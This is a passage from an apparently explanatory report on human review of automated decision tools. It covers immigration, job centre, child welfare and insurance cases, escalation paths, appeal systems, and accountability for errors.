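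On August 18, 2025, Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, about two automated tools that the Home Office uses in immigration operations. One is IPIC, and the other is used in reviews of migrants' GPS ankle tags. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* makes several legal arguments, including that human review is so weak that some decisions may be solely automated, in breach of data protection law. The charity wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. In the charity's announcement, Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor whose firm represents affected migrants, said that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons.

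The Home Office says that its staff make the decisions. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), from an earlier dispute over access to documents, records the department's position. Staff can accept or reject each recommendation, and the department encourages them to reject inappropriate ones. It sets no targets for either. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also says that IPIC only suggests which cases to move forward, and never whether to grant an application or bail. Privacy International doubts this because training materials mention recommendations about bail conditions and deportations.

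In that notice, the commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC, but was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents and did not test whether officials review recommendations properly. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator is investigating the 2025 complaint, and Privacy International's page on the case records no decision. An earlier complaint from the charity about the ankle tags themselves led to a formal warning to the Home Office.

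Both sides' descriptions of the tool could be accurate. A department can have no target for acceptances and still pressure officials to clear cases, which makes them more likely to press the quicker button. Each office's rejection rate would help settle the matter far more than another description of the software.

Organizations can reasonably require reviewers to explain why they reject a tool's output. Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm made decisions worse, as did hiring managers who made many exceptions. Requiring explanations might prevent some careless overrides, and the explanations help the organization see where the tool goes wrong. But the requirement also discourages good overrides, particularly by reviewers who are busy or unsure of themselves. It also doesn't address careless acceptances, which leave no explanation to examine.

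The benefits office's case record avoids this by asking for a reason both ways, at a price. If every decision at the benefits office needed a two-minute reason, reviewing all 1,000 claims would take up

$$1{,}000 \times 2 = 2{,}000 \text{ minutes},$$

or 28% of the day. If reviewers saw only the 200 flagged claims, the reasons would take 400 minutes, less than 6%. The reason should name the document that supports the decision, since reviewers can paste "I agree with the recommendation" into every file without opening any of them.

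### The Polish job centres

Polish job centre clerks had better evidence than many reviewers because they registered each unemployed person and conducted the interview that the profiling system used. But the form could record little of what they heard. AlgorithmWatch explains that a person could give any answer to the question "What is the main obstacle to returning to the job market?", and the clerk then had to match it with one of 22 options.

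Clerks still had information about the person that the computer lacked, and they had the formal authority to act on it. But lack of time and fear of their supervisors kept overrides to just under 1 in 100.

The managers who discouraged overrides may have thought they were following instructions. The labour ministry presented the profile as advice and left the final say to staff, but it also wanted job centres to make more standardized decisions, and every override makes decisions less standard. An organization that wants both staff discretion and standardization needs to tell managers which comes first when a clerk disagrees with the computer. Otherwise, managers will probably choose the goal that causes them less trouble.

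In many job centres the computer effectively decided, while in others staff treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment and sometimes adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected. All the centres worked under the same law and used the same software, so local management and habits probably explain much of the variation. This fits Sztandar-Sztanderska's findings on the influence of organization and professional norms. However, management styles were not randomly assigned, and the centres differed in other ways, including the people they served.

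The override rate may also understate how often clerks got the profile they wanted. A clerk who wanted a different profile could perhaps have chosen another of the 22 answers, and the statistics would have counted the result as an acceptance.

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be placed in the third profile, which brought little help. Even with more time, a clerk who sees one person at a time could hardly detect such a pattern. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system for a different reason, that parliament should have specified in law which data it could use, and the government decided to abolish it.

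### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Organizations can easily have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. A reviewer who sees the answer first may treat it as a starting point and look mainly for evidence that supports it. If she has to record her judgment first, she must examine the evidence and form a view, and the AI's answer then serves as a second opinion. Psychologists call such techniques *cognitive forcing*. The recorded judgments also show the organization what its reviewers would have decided alone.

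Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but controlled its answers so that it was right about 9 of the first 10 sounds, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10.

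Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half listened, gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. Then they saw the AI's answer, could listen again and gave a final answer.

Accuracy in the two groups combined fell from 81% in the first block of 10 to 58% in the last. Even in the first block, people with AI did worse than the AI's 90%. Judging first made no difference overall. In the last block, the group that judged first got 52% right, and the group that saw the AI's answer first got 65%. That gap has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, based on the reported spread of scores, so on its own it could be chance. The two groups' results did diverge significantly across the four blocks, but it's safer to conclude that judging first didn't help than that it did harm.

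In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers. It therefore disagreed with everyone whose first answer was right and agreed with everyone else. Participants' first answers were about as accurate as in earlier blocks, but their final answers were worse. The drop can only have come from people giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's.

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system was failing, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. On a five-point scale, average trust in the AI fell by less than half a point as it went from nearly always right to always wrong. Participants who judged first became less confident in their own first answers, even though these were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.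 If so, an organization should be careful about quoting a supplier's accuracy figure to reviewers, especially if nobody has checked it recently.

The experiment was limited because few real systems fail this completely within 40 cases, the researchers also paired each sound in the last block with a picture of a different recording, and participants had almost no other information about the patient. But participants had the original recording, could replay each sound as often as they liked, and could reject the AI's answer as easily as accept it. They still deferred to the AI, despite having several of the conditions that Cigna's doctors and the Polish clerks lacked.

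*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) asked online participants to choose ingredient swaps that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Combined, these three groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who received a suggestion with an ordinary explanation. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

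The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. The food experiment pooled three techniques, so it provides only indirect support for judging first. Its participants could also check a suggestion against what they knew about bread or rice, whereas someone who disagrees with an AI about a faint heart murmur can do little except listen again. Its AI also did not get worse during the session after an impressive introduction. Judging first may help most when the reviewer can find a concrete reason why the AI is wrong. This is a guess, but it favours using the technique in a benefits office, where reviewers can settle a disagreement by checking a payslip.

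Results from medicine without AI are no more encouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic error in a 2014 trial with medical students. It argues that a human check on AI works only if the person and the model make mistakes on different cases. This condition seems necessary but is clearly not sufficient. In the last block of the heart-sound trial, every correct first answer was on a case the AI got wrong, yet the participants lost much of that advantage.

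In Germany's PRAIM study of breast screening, radiologists read each image before any AI alert appeared. No group saw the alerts first, so the study doesn't show how much the order contributed to the results. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, also of breast screening, a high AI score led to a joint discussion, so nobody had to settle a disagreement alone.

The benefits office could copy this by locking the reviewer's first judgment and sending disagreements to a colleague. If first judgments differed from the AI as often as the overrides assumed earlier, the 200 flagged claims would produce about 27 disagreements a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 550 minutes, or under 8% of the reviewers' time. This would miss cases where the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake, but in the heart-sound trial it would have sent every correct first answer in the last block to a second person.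 Recording a first judgment may also help reviewers keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, though it takes longer.

### Which conditions have evidence behind them

Reviewers need enough time, since no one can examine a file in a second, but the evidence doesn't show how many minutes are enough. The benefits office's jump from a 30% to an 80% catch rate is still an assumption. The argument for giving reviewers the original evidence rests mostly on logic. If the pay record is out of date, a reviewer who sees only that record can't tell.

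Research on expertise mainly gives reasons not to rely on it. In the heart-sound trial, for instance, experience made no difference to the results. Evidence from Poland suggests that local managers have an influence, but it is only observational.

Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a recommendation is a plausible safeguard that adds little work, particularly when reviewers see few cases. The IPIC documents establish that the effort was unequal, but nobody has shown how many recommendations officials would have rejected if it had been equal. Researchers have tested having reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI output more directly than any of the other conditions, with mixed results, so an office that adopts this practice should not cut review time or drop other checks because of it.

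If the benefits office can make only one change, it should probably give reviewers fewer claims and the time to open the files, because a fairer form or a better order of work doesn't help a reviewer who never reads the payslip.

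## How a disagreement reaches someone with more authority

A reviewer who has read the payslip may still be unable to fix a problem she finds. At the benefits office, she can override the AI on a single claim, as reviewer 14 did, but she can't settle what an unclear income rule means or repair a system that keeps using old pay records. An *escalation path* is a set route for passing a case or concern to someone with more authority. Without one, she will probably ask whoever sits nearest or let the AI's recommendation stand.

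### The parts of an escalation path

The office has to decide in advance who may escalate, on what grounds, who receives the concern, how long they have, what happens to the claim meanwhile, who settles the matter and how the answer gets back to the people who run the AI system. Most of this depends on what the reviewer wants. She may be asking about one claim, reporting a pattern across many claims, or asking someone to stop the system. The office's rules might look like this:

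| | One claim | A pattern | A stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may start it | The reviewer | Any reviewer, or the analyst who counts overrides | Anyone who works with the system |
| Grounds | A document that conflicts with the AI output, or an unclear rule | Five overrides in a week for the same reason | Continuing harm that reviewers can't prevent claim by claim |
| Who receives it | Duty supervisor | Manager of the AI system | Duty supervisor |
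| Time limit | One working day | Five working days | One hour |
| Meanwhile | No refusal goes out, and existing payments continue | A person reviews every claim of that type | The AI's refusals of that type wait |
| Who settles it | Duty supervisor | Manager of the AI system | The supervisor can stop it; the head of the office decides when to restart |
| Who gets the answer | The reviewer and the manager of the AI system | All reviewers and the supplier | All staff, the supplier and affected claimants |

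The grounds for a disagreement should be specific enough for a supervisor to check, such as a February payslip. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers took notice of very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on past records and certain risk factors and lacked context. They seldom changed their decision to match the score. Their objections may often have been right, but a caseworker could raise them against almost any score, and a supervisor would find them much harder to check than a payslip.

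A strict rule about documents would exclude a reviewer who is uneasy about a claim but can't yet say why. The office could let her ask a colleague for a second opinion without giving a reason, and keep the formal path for disagreements she can explain.

The person who receives a disagreement needs time to read it and should have no incentive to dismiss it. In some Polish job centres, the clerks' managers discouraged overrides, so sending disagreements to them would have been useless.

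A time limit also needs a consequence. If the supervisor hasn't answered within a day, the claim should pass to her own manager.

Offices can easily neglect to report back how a disagreement was resolved. A supervisor may settle a claim correctly but record the result where only an auditor will find it. The reviewer then doesn't learn whether she was right, and the people who run the AI system don't hear about its error.

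### Three layers of oversight

Reviewers who correct claims one at a time can miss a fault that affects many claims. Suppose a fault in the supply of pay records causes 10 wrong refusals a day, all among the 200 claims that go to a person. With 20 reviewers, each sees one of these refusals about every two days, fixes it and thinks no more about it. Someone has to count overrides by reason to notice that there are 10 a day.

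The framework from Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, separates these jobs. It has at least three layers of oversight:

- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report for one patient.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with performance over days or weeks. A designer notices that accuracy is slipping and retrains the system, or a manager changes how staff use it.
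- *Compliance oversight* deals with legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

An overseer who finds a risk she can't reduce herself passes it to another layer. In the framework's radiology example, the radiologist overrides the AI for her patient and reports the odd results. A clinical safety officer looks for a pattern. A governance committee can then limit the AI to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the problem to the vendor. One person may work in more than one layer, which is probably unavoidable in a small office.

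Each layer needs someone in it, and those people need to tell one another about problems. In another of the framework's examples, an AI system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. It transcribes speech less accurately when the sound is poor, and less accurately still when the applicant's first language isn't English. These errors can lower the score. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable, and can ignore it. A technician watches error and fairness measures for the whole system, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems amount to unfair treatment. Each reports problems to the others.

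When Gaube and colleagues wrote down these roles and their decision thresholds, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. The technician and the compliance officers can each stop the scoring, everyone intervenes at their own discretion, and nobody has a deadline. A technician who notices low scores for one group could report them and consider the matter handed over, while a compliance officer waits for the technician to confirm the fault.

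The example is a written exercise, so it doesn't show how often real overseers leave a problem to each other. Gaube and colleagues conclude that overseers' roles need clearer definitions. For an escalation path, that should mean each type of concern has one named person who must answer it, however many others receive a copy.

### The authority to stop the system

The hiring manager in that example can ignore a score but has to ask someone else to stop the scoring. In the framework's account of air traffic control, controllers and their supervisors have more power. They can immediately override the AI's recommendations in their own sector and can disable a system that malfunctions, because aircraft in flight can't wait for a committee to decide. Experienced controllers also compare reports from different sectors to find recurring errors.

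In an office that processes claims, the staff closest to the work will usually see harm first. The office has time to consult senior managers, so it could let only them stop the processing, but a late stop lets wrong refusals go out. An unnecessary stop delays some claims, so whether the office can trust front-line staff to make the decision depends on how much work a stop would disrupt.

Suppose the office switches the AI off completely and a reviewer needs 36 minutes to decide a claim alone. The reviewers could decide only 200 claims a day, and another 800 would join the queue every day. Few supervisors would dare to cause that backlog on a suspicion. If they could stop only the refusals that rely on employers' pay records, say 40 a day, the reviewers would need 1,440 minutes to decide those claims themselves. That is a fifth of their time, which is a lot but possible. An office that can't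 stop part of its system, or has no plan for working without it, has given its staff something close to the pseudo-options that Sterz and colleagues warn against.

A decision to stop also has to block the software's next step. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) makes this point about AI systems that write code, where a reviewer can record a rejection and the software can still carry on. In the benefits office, a supervisor might mark a batch of refusals as "on hold" in the case system while another program prints and posts the letters overnight.

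### The Allegheny hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers rare field evidence on an escalation rule. Call workers at its child welfare hotline decide whether to screen in a report of possible abuse or neglect for investigation or screen it out. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on hundreds of items in public records. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will later place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the report.

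If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker can still screen it out if a supervisor approves.

Then a technical fault made database queries return zeros in place of the correct values, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect histories. Most scores were still right or close, but some reports wrongly showed a flag and others wrongly lacked one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers saw and decided. They used data from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out reports where workers had no choice, such as those the county must investigate by law, which left 11,802 referrals.

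| Reports | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Should have had a flag, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Should have had a flag, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Showed a flag | 66% |
| Showed a flag by mistake | 57% |

The share of reports that workers screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has staff for. The tool changed which reports they chose. Workers still screened out about a third of flagged reports, so the need for approval didn't stop them from disagreeing with the tool.

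Workers followed mistaken flags less often than flags in general, but they still followed more than half of them. The 66% rate for all flags includes the mistaken ones, so the gap between correct and mistaken flags was somewhat wider than 9 percentage points. Some of the families flagged by mistake may have needed an investigation anyway for reasons that came up in the call.

Workers were better at catching scores that were too low, and they could act on those without a supervisor. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They seem to have chosen well. After investigating, social workers accepted for services more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

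Workers also screened in about the same share of reports that should have had a flag, whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. This makes it hard to attribute the whole rise from 58% to 71% to the flag and its approval rule, because workers treated similar reports much the same without a flag. The comparison is rough, because scores that far off were uncommon.

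These workers caught errors when so many other reviewers don't, and De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute this mainly to the evidence they had. Workers heard the allegation and could look up the family's records themselves, where the history was correct even when the tool's version was wrong. They had time to look, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Workers hired later might not do as well. The tool gave a score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

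These are informed guesses. The researchers studied past decisions and couldn't change one condition at a time, so they can't tell whether the approval rule made decisions better or worse. They counted final decisions, which don't show how often supervisors refused a request or workers decided not to make one. They also used the tool's own recalculated score as the correct one, so a worker could match it and still misjudge the danger to a child.

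The workers apparently corrected for the fault without discovering it, since De-Arteaga and colleagues say only that the workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed its data. A supervisor learns about only one family from a request for approval, so somebody would have had to compare many requests to suspect the database.

Allegheny County's *Developing predictive risk models support child maltreatment hotline screening decisions* (2019) reports that the county replaced the version of the tool in the study in December 2018, after an independent evaluation. The county's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting call screeners and their supervisors, and cites an independent ethical review that found it appropriate. Project Milk Carton's *The Number That Knocks* (2026), a critical article in an advocacy newsletter, reports that a federal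 inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 with no published findings.

### Requiring approval only for overrides

Under Allegheny's rule, a worker needed approval to skip an investigation when a child's score was high, but she could order one on her own authority when the score was low. The county presumably considered missing a child in danger the worse mistake, though an unnecessary investigation can harm a family too.

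The benefits office could go further and require a supervisor's approval for every override. Under the earlier assumptions, reviewers override the AI on about 27 of the 200 flagged claims each day. If each approval takes 20 minutes, the office needs

$$27 \times 20 = 540 \text{ minutes} = 9 \text{ hours}, \qquad \frac{9}{6} = 1.5 \text{ supervisors}.$$

A single supervisor could settle only 18 of the 27 overrides that arrive each day. The other 9 would wait, and the backlog would reach 45 by the end of a five-day week. Reviewers would soon learn that they can finish a claim the same day if they agree with the AI.

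Of the 27 overrides, about 24 are correct and 3.4 are wrong on average. Even a supervisor who stops every wrong one leaves the office worse off if the rule also loses more than

$$\frac{3.4}{24} = 14\%$$

of the correct ones. That figure has to cover the good overrides that the supervisor rejects and those that reviewers never propose because they dread the conversation. In an office like the Polish job centres, the second group alone could easily exceed it.

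Supervisors still have a reasonable argument for checking overrides first, because on these assumptions about 12% of overrides are wrong, compared with 3.5% of decisions where reviewers agree with the AI. In 9 hours a supervisor would find 3.4 errors among the overrides but only about 1 among the same number of agreements. The argument is stronger for the hurried reviewers who check every claim, because more than half of their overrides are wrong.

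But a supervisor who sees only overrides misses the 6 errors a day that reviewers look at and let through. Because she hears about many cases where reviewers trusted the AI too little and none where they trusted it too much, she may well conclude that distrust is the office's main problem.

The office could probably use the same 9 hours better by copying Allegheny's one-sided rule. In the office's example, a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong payment, so the office could require approval only when a reviewer wants to refuse a claim that the AI would pay. Reviewer 14's decision to pay housing support would then take effect at once. If 9 of the 27 overrides are refusals of this kind, checking them would take 3 hours, and the supervisor could spend the other 6 checking 18 randomly chosen cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI.

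### Appeals by the people affected

Reviewers can escalate only the claims they see. The office's 800 unread claims contain about 20 errors a day, and in many of those cases the claimant may be the only person who knows that something is wrong. An appeal lets the claimant start the escalation from outside the office.

Medicare Advantage has one of the best-documented appeal routes. Its plans are private health insurance for people on Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older and disabled people. The plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. *Reconsideration by the Medicare Advantage (Part C) Health Plan*, from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes the appeal steps.

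1. The patient, a representative or the patient's doctor asks the plan to reconsider, within 65 days of the refusal notice.
2. The plan has 30 days to answer a standard request about future treatment and 72 hours for an urgent one. If a doctor asks for the urgent route, the plan must use it.
3. If the plan still refuses any part of the request, it must send the file to an independent reviewer. The patient doesn't have to ask.

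Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the plan can't avoid the third step by delaying, because a missed deadline counts as a refusal and the file goes to the independent reviewer. The benefits office could adopt the same rule for its own supervisors.

Who rehears a case matters as much as how quickly they do it. Federal rules cover complaints in certain plans that combine Medicare with Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. According to a copy of the rules on the website CustomsMobile, the person deciding a complaint must have had no earlier part in the matter and must not work under anyone who did. Excluding subordinates is sensible because few people want to tell their manager she was wrong. But even a colleague without that worry may apply the same rule in the same way as the first reviewer, as the second Cigna doctor did with the vitamin D test.

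Even a fair hearing may come too late. Patients who appeal a denial of post-hospital care usually wait in hospital for the answer, often for five or six days, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). The extra days raise their risk of infections and falls.

The automatic third step seems to make a difference. Medicaid managed care plans have no such step, so a patient who loses the first appeal has to request a state hearing herself. Patients did so for only 2% of the denials that these plans upheld, according to *New OIG Report Examines Prior Authorization Denials in Medicaid MCOs*, a summary of 2019 data by the health policy research group KFF. Only about a third of first appeals in Medicaid succeeded, a far smaller share than in Medicare Advantage. Medicare Advantage plans may review first appeals more carefully because an outside reviewer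 will check the denials they uphold. But the two programmes cover different people and treatments, so the comparison can't prove this.

### Why overturn rates mislead

In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions and denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. Insurers fully or partly reversed the original decision in 80.7% of those appeals, a share called the *overturn rate*.

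It is tempting to conclude that about four in five denials were wrong. But the successful appeals make up only

$$0.115 \times 0.807 = 9.3\%$$

of all denials, and nobody appealed 88.5% of them. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the true share of mistaken denials could be as low as 9.3% (if nobody else had a good case) or as high as 97.8% (if everybody else did). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 80.7% too high as an estimate for all denials. On the other hand, some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

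A reversal doesn't always mean the first decision was careless. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal supplied. In that case, the insurer might have been right to refuse on the evidence it had, though it could also have phoned the doctor to ask for the document.

Comparisons between insurers are also hard to interpret. Patients appealed 1.6% of Kaiser's denials and 19.9% of CVS's. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of its appealed denials and Centene reversed 95.5%. A low reversal rate could mean that an insurer makes good first decisions or that it rejects good appeals. If an organization sets its appeal staff a target for fewer reversals, it will be impossible to tell which is true, because staff can meet the target by upholding more denials.

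KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the largest insurers' Medicare Advantage plans denied 12% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of appealed denials. That reversal rate is lower than the 2024 rate, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2024 figures cover all Medicare Advantage insurers and include urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals behind the 2025 percentages, so one that reports a reversal rate of zero may have rejected every appeal or received none.

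Overturn rates also vary widely by type of care. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on care after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 Medicare Advantage companies. The companies denied 12% of requests for a place in a skilled nursing facility. Patients appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People*. For long-term care hospitals, HealthDay reports that the companies denied 65% of requests but reversed only 36% of the denials that patients appealed. Someone judging the companies by overturn rates alone would worry more about nursing facilities than long-term care hospitals, where the companies denied most requests. The inspector general's staff said the data couldn't show how many denials were improper.

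HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, calls the pattern in nursing facilities a system designed to make people give up. The figures can't show what anyone intended. But a company that reverses 95% of the denials it reconsiders should find out what its first reviewers lack, such as documents or the time to read them.

All these figures cover every denial, and nobody can yet separate out those in which AI played a part. A bill in Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they deny with the help of technology such as AI. The closest available figures concern naviHealth, whose prediction algorithm is the subject of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth. NaviHealth handled half of the nursing facility requests and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% at companies that handled requests themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight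 MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services*, a hospital association's summary. On appeal, the insurers reversed 97% of its denials. These numbers are consistent with an algorithm that leads staff to refuse too often, but also with pressure on staff to meet targets or a different mix of patients.

The benefits office should expect appeals to reveal few of its mistakes. If it wrongly refuses 10 claims a day and claimants appeal as often as Medicare Advantage patients do, they will appeal about one of those refusals. Claimants have even less reason to appeal a payment they shouldn't have received.

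Someone has to reopen cases that nobody appealed to learn whether they were decided correctly. Medicare's administrators review a sample of prior authorization denials every year, according to HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans*. Rehearing 20 unappealed refusals a week at 36 minutes each would take the benefits office 720 minutes, or 2% of its weekly review time.

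## Who answers for the decision

When the benefits office reopens old refusals, it will sometimes find that it wrongly turned a claimant down months ago. Someone then owes her an explanation. A reviewer signed the refusal, but a manager set the reviewer's caseload, an executive bought the AI system and a vendor built it, and each can plausibly say that another is responsible.

The political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines *accountability* as a relation in which one party has to explain and justify their conduct to another, who can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A reviewer who writes reasons that nobody reads isn't accountable for them, and an executive who apologizes to a committee that has no power over her isn't accountable to it.

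An organization can choose an *accountable owner*, the named person who must explain a class of decisions and bears consequences for them. It can't control whom newspapers blame or whom a court finds liable. Blame is a judgment that someone did wrong, and people can blame a reviewer without hearing her explanation. A party is legally liable when the law requires it to pay or suffer a penalty. It can be liable without having done anything wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

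### The matching principle

Nobody should answer for what they had no power, time or information to change. This principle closely follows Sterz and colleagues' conditions for moral responsibility, and it is easiest to test with numbers.

Suppose the office's reviewers check all 1,000 claims. On the earlier assumptions, 54 wrong decisions go out each day, all signed by a reviewer. Of these, 35 are AI errors that reviewers missed and 19 are errors that reviewers added. With 36 minutes per claim instead of 7.2, they would have missed only 10 of the AI's errors. The other 25 result from the caseload, which reviewers don't set.

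If reviewers see only the 200 flagged claims, 29.4 wrong decisions go out. Of these, 20 are in claims that no reviewer opened, 6 are errors that reviewers missed and 3.4 are wrong overrides. Reviewers can answer for at most

$$\frac{6 + 3.4}{29.4} = 32\%.$$

The manager who chose the triggers should be able to explain the other 20. She may have a good explanation, since spending 36 minutes on each claim would take 100 reviewers and she has 20. In that case, the executive who sets the budget has to explain why 20 reviewers are enough.

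| | Controls | Should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The decision on a claim she has time to examine | Whether she opened the file, and the reason she recorded |
| Manager | Caseloads, triggers and who hears disagreements | Errors in unread claims, and reviewers with too little time |
| Executive | Budget, staff targets and the choice to use AI | Staffing that makes review nominal, and targets that punish overrides |
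| Vendor | The model, its testing and what customers learn about it | Faults it could have found, and changes it made without notice |

The vendor's responsibility is the hardest to determine. In the example claim, the AI system correctly read the pay record the office gave it, but the record was out of date. The office should answer for that, unless the vendor promised that its system would reject old records. If the vendor changes the model overnight and refusals double, the office couldn't have prevented the fault, but it can still answer for how long it took to notice.

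People can abuse the principle by staying ignorant. An executive who never asks for the catch rate can truthfully say she didn't know it was 30%. "Information" therefore has to include whatever she could easily have found out.

A strict reading could also leave nobody to answer for some errors, for example when the vendor doesn't know that the office's records are old and the office doesn't know how heavily the system relies on them. An accountable owner solves this because she must explain every decision in the class she owns, including those she couldn't have prevented. Penalties should still depend on what each person could have changed.

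### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person closest to a mistake often bears the consequences. Madeleine Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish, quoted in the European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch briefing, explains that in an automated system the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

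One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious mistakes, but those mistakes were foreseeable from the way work was divided between them and the automation. An account that ends with "pilot error" gives nobody a reason to change that division.

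A person in a crumple zone, who takes the blame for a wider system's failure, may still be partly at fault. The Detroit detective who relied on a false facial recognition match may well have done poor work, but the police chief also knew that the system was nearly always wrong. Organizations can check whether an internal investigation could lead to a change in a caseload, a target or a contract, because if it can only lead to retraining or dismissing a reviewer, they have decided in advance who is at fault.

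### What accountability does to judgment

An organization might accept that accountability can be unfair and still want more of it, because people who expect to explain their decisions may check more carefully. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) tested accountability as a remedy for this bias with two groups of people.

In the best-known experiment (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those who had to account for their speed, or for how well they tracked a target, showed no such benefit. People apparently improve at what they will have to explain, so scoring reviewers on speed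 may not help them catch errors.

The result is less certain for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through similar situations and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But that comparison was made after the fact, so careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. Perhaps an experimenter's instruction adds little for professionals who are already responsible for hundreds of lives.

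Later studies also had mixed results. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* gave 52 students an aid for telling friend from enemy that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, except when they were accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision didn't help, but showing them a candidate's ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did.

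These findings may be compatible. Telling reviewers "you are responsible" doesn't create accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody questions them afterwards. A line on the screen saying that the human makes the final decision is therefore unlikely to have much effect. But there is little evidence, and Wilkins found surprisingly little research on accountability between people and automation in a thesis on the subject.

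Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on judgment without automation and concluded that accountability makes people think more carefully mainly when they know about it before they decide and don't know what their audience wants to hear. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to agree with it. A reviewer who knows that a supervisor dislikes overrides may therefore try harder to avoid overriding the AI without getting better at finding its errors.

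It also matters whether people answer for how they reached a decision (the process) or for whether it was right (the outcome). Earlier laboratory work favoured process. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament with thousands of participants, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew with time. Those who answered for their methods shared more useful knowledge with others. Making forecasters answer for both kept some of each benefit.

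Unlike forecasters, reviewers at the benefits office mostly don't learn whether they were right, because few wrong decisions lead to an appeal. If the office judged reviewers by the mistakes that happened to surface, they would learn to avoid the kind that surfaces. The office should probably judge them mainly on process, such as whether they opened the payslip, and on outcomes only where somebody has rechecked a fair sample of decisions.

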